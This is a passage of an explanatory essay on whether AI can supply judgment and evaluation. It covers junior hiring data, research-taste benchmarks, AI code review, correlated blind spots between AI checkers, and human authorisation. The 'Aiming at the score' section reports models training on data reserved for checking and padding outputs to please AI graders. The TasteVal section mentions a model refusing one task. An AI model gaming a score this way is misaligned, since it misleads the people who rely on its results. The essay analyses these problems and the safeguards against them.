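Hosseini and Lichtinger found a similar pattern inside companies, using the résumés of about 65 million US workers. They counted a company as adopting generative AI if it had advertised for people to integrate it. Within six quarters of early 2023, junior employment at these companies had fallen about 9 percent relative to other companies, mainly because they hired fewer junior employees. Senior employment showed no break in its trend, which is what we would expect from the first ten years of the cohort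 example.

Remote work could explain much of this. Lambert and Schindler point out that the jobs most exposed to AI are mostly jobs that people can do from home. Companies might hire fewer juniors for those jobs because beginners are harder to train at a distance. When Lambert and Schindler included both factors in their analysis of hiring, the effect of AI shrank sharply and often became indistinguishable from zero, while the effect of remote work remained.

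Gan's own test also found no effect. Using US survey data from 2019 to 2025, Gan checked whether white-collar workers aged 22 to 30 had become less likely to have a job, relative to those aged 35 to 64, in occupations that involve more execution or more tasks that AI can do. The test could reliably detect a change of about 0.8 percentage points. But it covers only people who are working or looking for work, and it classifies unemployed people by their last job. If a graduate wanted to be an analyst but became a waiter, the test doesn't count that as a lost analyst job.

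Even perfect hiring data would not fully show whether juniors are learning to judge. A company can keep hiring juniors but have them pass requests to agents all day, or it can hire fewer and train them better.

Nobody has yet observed the shortage of evaluators that AI is predicted to cause. Gan calls the prediction untested, and the lags mean that a shortage could hardly have appeared by now. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that current evidence doesn't prove that AI is eroding learning on a large scale, and that existing data couldn't reveal it. Experiments measure what people learn, but not on the scale at which people now use AI, and records of AI use cover far more people but don't show what they learned.

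Employers could look for a loss of skill before the 2030s. Each year, the espresso company could give its second-year analysts a memo with known errors and have them check it without AI. If each new group found fewer errors than the one before, the company would have years to change their training before they became senior reviewers.

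## Whether AI can supply the judgment itself

A shortage of experienced reviewers would matter much less if AI could do the reviewing. The claim that it can't (c) is partly that AI's judgment lags behind its ability to carry out tasks. Agents can now finish tasks that take a person a week, but they may still be poor at deciding which tasks are worth doing and whether the results are good. Most tests of this come from AI research, a field that AI companies badly want to automate.

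### Choosing the next step

Anthropic picked 129 moments when its own researchers could have done better. Each came from a Claude Code session between January and March 2026 in which someone working on an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing, took a detour before getting back on track. Anthropic gave various Claude models only the work up to that point and asked for a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better.

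Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51 percent of the time. Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time in April 2026.

The test used only moments when the researcher had gone wrong, so the result doesn't mean that Mythos Preview has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic acknowledges this and ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong. In those cases, the models' suggestions won only about 20 percent of the time.

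Neither figure measures how a model would do over a whole working day. A model that wins 64 percent of the time when the researcher's move is weak and 20 percent when the move is strong would match the researcher overall only if about 68 percent of the researcher's moves were weak (0.68 × 64 + 0.32 × 20 ≈ 50), which seems far too many. The rise from 51 to 64 percent is more informative, since both models were tested on the same moments.

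The judge also knew how the researcher's detour had ended, whereas nobody had tried the model's suggestion, so it had no chance to fail.

### Designing experiments

A test of judgment is more convincing if someone carries out what the AI proposes. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) did this with 20 models and 24 human experts on eight AI research tasks, in areas such as choosing training data for language models. The models and experts only described experiments and interpreted the results. The same coding agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran all the code so that programming skill wouldn't affect the comparison. Each attempt could use one high-end AI chip for up to 40 hours.

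Jaffe and Sherburn measured how much computing time each model needed to reach a given score. If the best expert needs 40 hours to reach a score and a model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 compared with the best human attempt at each task. The multiplier for o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, was 0.07, which means the experts could match its final result in about three hours.

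The comparison put the models at a disadvantage in one respect, because it set a model's average attempt against the best of at least two experts. Opus 5.5 also cost $282 per attempt, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including pay. But its confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because results varied greatly between tasks. It also refused to do one of the eight tasks.

Since December 2025, the multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months. The length of tasks agents can complete has doubled at a similar rate, so judgment isn't lagging as measured by the multiplier. But the models' final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of speeding up.

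The two trends can differ this much because progress on a task usually slows down. Suppose an expert gets 95 percent of the way to a final score in 20 hours and needs another 20 for the rest. A model that gets 95 percent of the way in 40 hours has a multiplier of 0.5, and one that reaches the final score in 40 hours has a multiplier of 1, although their results are nearly the same. The multiplier can therefore rise quickly while the work improves only modestly.

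Models were still worse than the experts at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest experts first measured how much scores varied by chance, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. An AI can therefore be more efficient than experts overall but worse at this part of evaluation, which matters a great deal when data are noisy.

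Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 of the final submissions by originality. None contained a component new to the research literature. But none of the experts' submissions did either, so the tasks may not have required invention.

### Choosing between proposals

Models do much worse at judging research that nobody has carried out. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 AI safety research proposals and asked ten safety researchers to score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers read each proposal for about six minutes, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

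The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart and felt strongly confident about. In each pair, the AI has to pick the proposal the researcher preferred. The best model, Fable 5, did so 60 percent of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would do so 77 percent of the time.

With 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so Fable 5's score was barely distinguishable from chance. It was also the best of 19 models, and if all 19 had guessed independently, the top score would have averaged about 60 percent. Fable 5's score did rise from 48 to 60 percent when it had more time to reason, which is a weak sign of real ability. But Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out after Fable 5, scored near chance.

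Some of the models' mistakes had little to do with research. Reversing the order of two proposals changed the probability a model gave by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to.

The human figure of 77 percent needs as much care as the models' figures. Researchers agreed with one another only 53 percent of the time before they discussed the proposals and without the filter for confidence. Some disagreements were mundane, and in 17 percent of cases, according to Baig and colleagues, one researcher had misread the proposal. The 77 percent covers only pairs where one choice seemed clearly better, and it describes people who had discussed the proposals with a colleague, while the models chose without any discussion.

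TASTE also measures agreement with researchers, not whether the research would have worked. In the studies by Si and colleagues, experts' scores for a proposal were only weakly related to their scores for the finished project, so a model could disagree with the safety researchers and be right. The models' low scores on TASTE are good evidence that current models can't stand in for these researchers, but weaker evidence that the models would choose worse projects.

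### Why quick feedback helps

Claude models beat the best experts at the kind of research judgment tested in TasteVal, but barely beat chance at the kind tested in TASTE. Quick feedback probably explains much of the difference. Scoring an attempt in TasteVal typically took less than ten minutes, so a model could see its score and try something else. In TASTE, it had one guess and was never told the answer.

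Suppose an AI picks a good experiment 30 percent of the time and an expert does 60 percent of the time. If the AI can try three experiments and see which works, it succeeds 66 percent of the time (1 − 0.7³), slightly more often than the expert does with one. With ten tries, it succeeds 97 percent of the time. But if each try means opening a warehouse in Poland and waiting two years, the AI also gets only one try, and the expert is twice as likely to succeed.

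Ryan Greenblatt makes a similar argument in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (April 2026). When tasks are easy to check, AI companies can score them and train models on them, and a model can catch its own mistakes as it works. Greenblatt thinks the second benefit matters more. Greenblatt estimates that AI can complete software tasks about 20 times as long as those it can complete on METR's tests, provided the tasks are easy to check and need no new ideas.

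Greenblatt also thinks that AI's taste and judgment are improving "substantially slower" than its general ability to work as an agent, but doesn't say how much slower. Greenblatt guesses that pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text, improves at a third to a half of the rate of AI as a whole, and that taste depends mostly on pretraining, except in fields where companies train models directly. If so, taste would improve at about the same rate as pretraining outside those fields. Greenblatt adds that pretraining might speed up in 2026.

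When Greenblatt tried to automate small safety research projects, the biggest obstacle was the AI's poor judgment. It made bad choices or mistook weak results for good ones. Greenblatt often got around this by having it do the project far more thoroughly, including a lot of low-value work. That only works when experiments are cheap to run, and Greenblatt thought AI was at least several years from using expensive resources as efficiently as top experts. TasteVal doesn't settle whether that estimate is right, because 40 hours on its single chip cost only about $100.

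#### Taking the score away

Jaffe and Sherburn tested directly how much the score matters. On four of their tasks, they told models that a score existed but hid both the score and how they calculated it. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four tasks, either drop could be due to chance. The experts used for comparison could see their scores and would presumably also have done worse without them. If hiding the score also halved Opus 5.5's multiplier, the multiplier would fall to about 1.1, roughly level with experts who could see their scores.

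Agents have done very well when people supplied both the goal and the score. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of them an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The score was how much they closed the gap between the weak model's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves. However, they had perhaps ten times as many working hours as the researchers, and their method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

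In a later experiment by Anthropic, agents tried to reduce ten known kinds of misbehaviour in AI models. Their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours, and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Giving the agents the researchers' ideas at the start didn't improve their results, so the agents may not need people's suggestions for problems this well defined.

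Agents had far more freedom, and no score to improve, when they tried to answer the main questions of two unpublished papers. According to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), they did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors gave the results 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents misjudged what a publishable paper requires, drifted from their instructions and were bad at abandoning approaches that weren't working.

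These tests also differ in the kind of taste they measure. *TastyBench*, an earlier attempt to measure research taste, separates strategic taste (choosing problems) from tactical taste (choosing how to tackle them). TasteVal measures only tactical taste, while TASTE measures mostly strategic taste. Models might be worse at choosing problems even with quick feedback. This is hard to test because the value of a problem usually becomes clear only after someone has spent months on it.

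### Reviewing finished work

AI can also judge work after it is done. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer checks each proposed code change for bugs and security flaws before anyone can merge it. The company tested the reviewer on old code and found that reviewing every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot site.

All of those bugs had got past some very good engineers, so catching a third of them is a real gain, though two-thirds would still have got through. The figure also leaves out false alarms, which matter because a reviewer that objected to every change would have caught all of the bugs.

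False alarms seem to be common in public projects. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026) studied AI-written pull requests that had received comments but no formal verdict. Projects merged 45 percent of those that only AI tools had reviewed and 68 percent of those that only people had reviewed. In 60 percent of 98 abandoned pull requests that only AI tools had reviewed, at most 30 percent of the comments mentioned a significant problem.

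This doesn't show that AI reviews cause people to abandon work, because maintainers may leave the changes they care about least to the tools. Chowdhury and colleagues also didn't measure noise in the changes that projects merged, and they identified significant problems partly by looking for keywords. Still, a maintainer who has to read ten comments to find two useful ones gains less than you would expect from the number of comments.

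### When evaluation becomes cheap

Some people expect evaluation to become so cheap that it is no longer scarce. In September 2026, TypeSafe AI released Jev, a model that returns decisions and probabilities instead of prose so that other software can act on them immediately. TypeSafe named it after William Stanley Jevons, the 19th-century economist who argued that more efficient steam engines would increase coal consumption by making coal cheaper to use.

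Hill (2026), in *Judgement in the Age of Jev*, asks whether the same could happen to evaluation. A company that checks a tenth of its transactions could check them all. It could assess a proposal against twenty criteria instead of three, and begin before the proposal is finished. In Gan's formula for the share of outputs that get checked, the share of checking that machines can do (*m*) would approach 1, and output could grow without more reviewers.

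Catalini and colleagues expect machines to take over more of the checking as experts turn what they know into training data. Experts can profit from producing this data even though it helps train their replacements, a situation Catalini and colleagues call the Codifier's Curse.

Hill doesn't claim that this abundance has arrived, and thinks that cheap machine evaluation might create work for people. Suppose the espresso company gets 10,000 warranty claims a year and its staff check a random sample of 1,000. An AI then checks all 10,000 and passes the doubtful ones to the staff. They have 500 claims to check if the AI passes on 5 percent, but 1,500 if it passes on 15 percent. Checking suspicious claims may be a better use of their time than checking a random sample, but in the second case the company needs more of their time than before.

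Even a quick evaluation needs a criterion. An AI can check a thousand investments against a required rate of return in seconds, but somebody has to decide whether the rate of return is what matters. Anthropic similarly says that its staff now produce far more ideas, tools and simulations with AI than the company can pursue, so it still has to choose among promising options.

### When maker and checker share a blind spot

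Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to check AI creates false confidence. Suppose an agent's memos contain 100 errors, and 30 of them come from a mistake the AI checker also makes, such as counting a Polish bakery that sells coffee as a café. The checker finds none of those 30 and 90 percent of the other 70, so it misses 37. A company that had tested the checker only by planting errors of the other kind would have expected it to miss 10.

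Adding more checkers can help much less than their number suggests. Hill cites a study by Kohli in which nine leading models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another. The models tended to make the same mistakes, so their nine votes carried about as much information as two independent ones. If each checker misses a fifth of errors, nine independent checkers would together miss about one error in two million, while two would miss one in 25. Kohli's estimate of two independent votes applies to those models and that task.

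Checkers can lack the same information as well as share mistaken beliefs. If someone summarises the Polish memo and leaves out the warning that all the sales data come from Warsaw, every AI that reads only the summary will miss the problem, however capable it is.

People share blind spots too. An analyst may overlook whatever the boss who trained her overlooks. A second checker is useful because it differs from the first, and it needn't be human to differ. Anthropic's automated reviewer may have done well on old bugs partly because people had written the code. Now that Claude writes most of the company's code, a Claude reviewer might miss a larger share of bugs. Hill suggests seeking independence through different evidence, different methods or human expertise. For the espresso company, that could mean phoning thirty of the cafés on the agent's list.

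Some of the evidence about AI judgment is weaker because it relies on AI judges. In one comparison, a Claude judged whether other Claudes had chosen better next steps than Anthropic's researchers. It probably wasn't heavily biased towards the other Claudes, since it preferred their suggestions only 20 percent of the time when the researcher's move was strong. In TasteVal, an auditor running on Opus 5.5 checked every attempt for cheating, including those by Opus 5.5, and found none in the best models' final submissions. People confirmed the cases it flagged, but that can't reveal cheating the auditor missed.

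### Aiming at the score

An AI that works towards a score may find ways to raise it without doing what people wanted. The most common violation in TasteVal, which accounted for a third of the invalid submissions, was training on data that the rules reserved for checking progress. Jaffe and Sherburn designed the tasks and instructions to prevent cheating, and they think this is partly why it was rare among the best models. A company that writes a scoring rule quickly won't have taken as much care.

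The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks current models are prone to this. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user meant. This is one person's impression and not a measurement, but it describes a problem with using one AI to grade another as a way around the bottleneck. If the espresso company's grader gives higher marks to memos that cite many sources, an agent can add thirty sources that nobody needs, and the memo will get the same high mark even if the grader is run a hundred times.

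The problem arises where AI otherwise does best, because the quick score that lets an agent make up for poor judgment also gives it something to exploit. One protection is to hide the final test from the agent. TasteVal showed models their scores on one set of examples but based their results on a hidden set. A manager can do the same by checking a few things she hasn't told the agent she will check. This works for facts such as café counts, but less well for the advice to enter Poland, because she has no hidden answer to compare the advice with.

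### Being able to judge and being allowed to decide

Even if an AI could judge the Polish memo better than any director, the company might still need a director's signature. Hill therefore separates evaluation, which is judging how well something meets a criterion, from authorisation, which is judging whether the grounds are good enough for an authorised person to commit the organisation. Authorisation doesn't automatically take less work when evaluation does.

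The review tools that Chowdhury and colleagues studied left comments on pull requests, but none approved or rejected a change on its own. The company that doubled its output had begun to let AI approve some changes. An organisation can expand or restrict an AI's authority even if the AI's judgment stays the same. It can withhold authority from a system that is more accurate than its staff, or give it to one that is less accurate.

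A person can remain responsible for decisions without reading every one. A director could authorise a class of decisions in advance, for example by letting an AI approve any refund below 200 euros if it is at least 95 percent confident that the claim is valid. The rule might take an afternoon to write and could then cover thousands of refunds. But whoever sets the 95 percent threshold also decides which cases a person will see. Hill points out that setting such a threshold is a decision about authority, although it may look like a technical one. The threshold is also only as good as the AI's confidence estimates, which someone has to check against whether the claims turned out to be valid.

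Making someone responsible for work gives little protection if that person can't check or change it. A director who signs forty memos a day without reading them can be blamed for errors but doesn't catch any. Hill argues that formal accountability offers limited assurance when the responsible person lacks important facts or can't effectively intervene, and cites work by Elish on how blame for failures in complex automated systems can fall on their human operators. When law or custom requires a signature but the signer isn't given time to read, the requirement neither slows the work nor makes it safer.

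There are two reasons to keep people responsible even when AI judges better. Someone who can lose a licence or a job has a personal reason to be careful, and a customer who suffers a loss needs someone to claim against. But a company can compensate customers without a person reading the work. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to sell insured results, so that whoever supplies the AI's work also pays when it is wrong. Suppose one market memo in 1,000 contains an error that costs 50,000 euros. Covering these errors costs an average of 50 euros per memo, before the insurer's costs and profit, while three hours of a manager's time costs about 135 euros.

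The insurer would need a record of past losses to set that price, and for decisions like entering Poland it would have to wait years for one. It would also have to plan for errors that many customers share. If a thousand companies use the same model and it gets a Polish tax rule wrong, their claims will all arrive in the same year.
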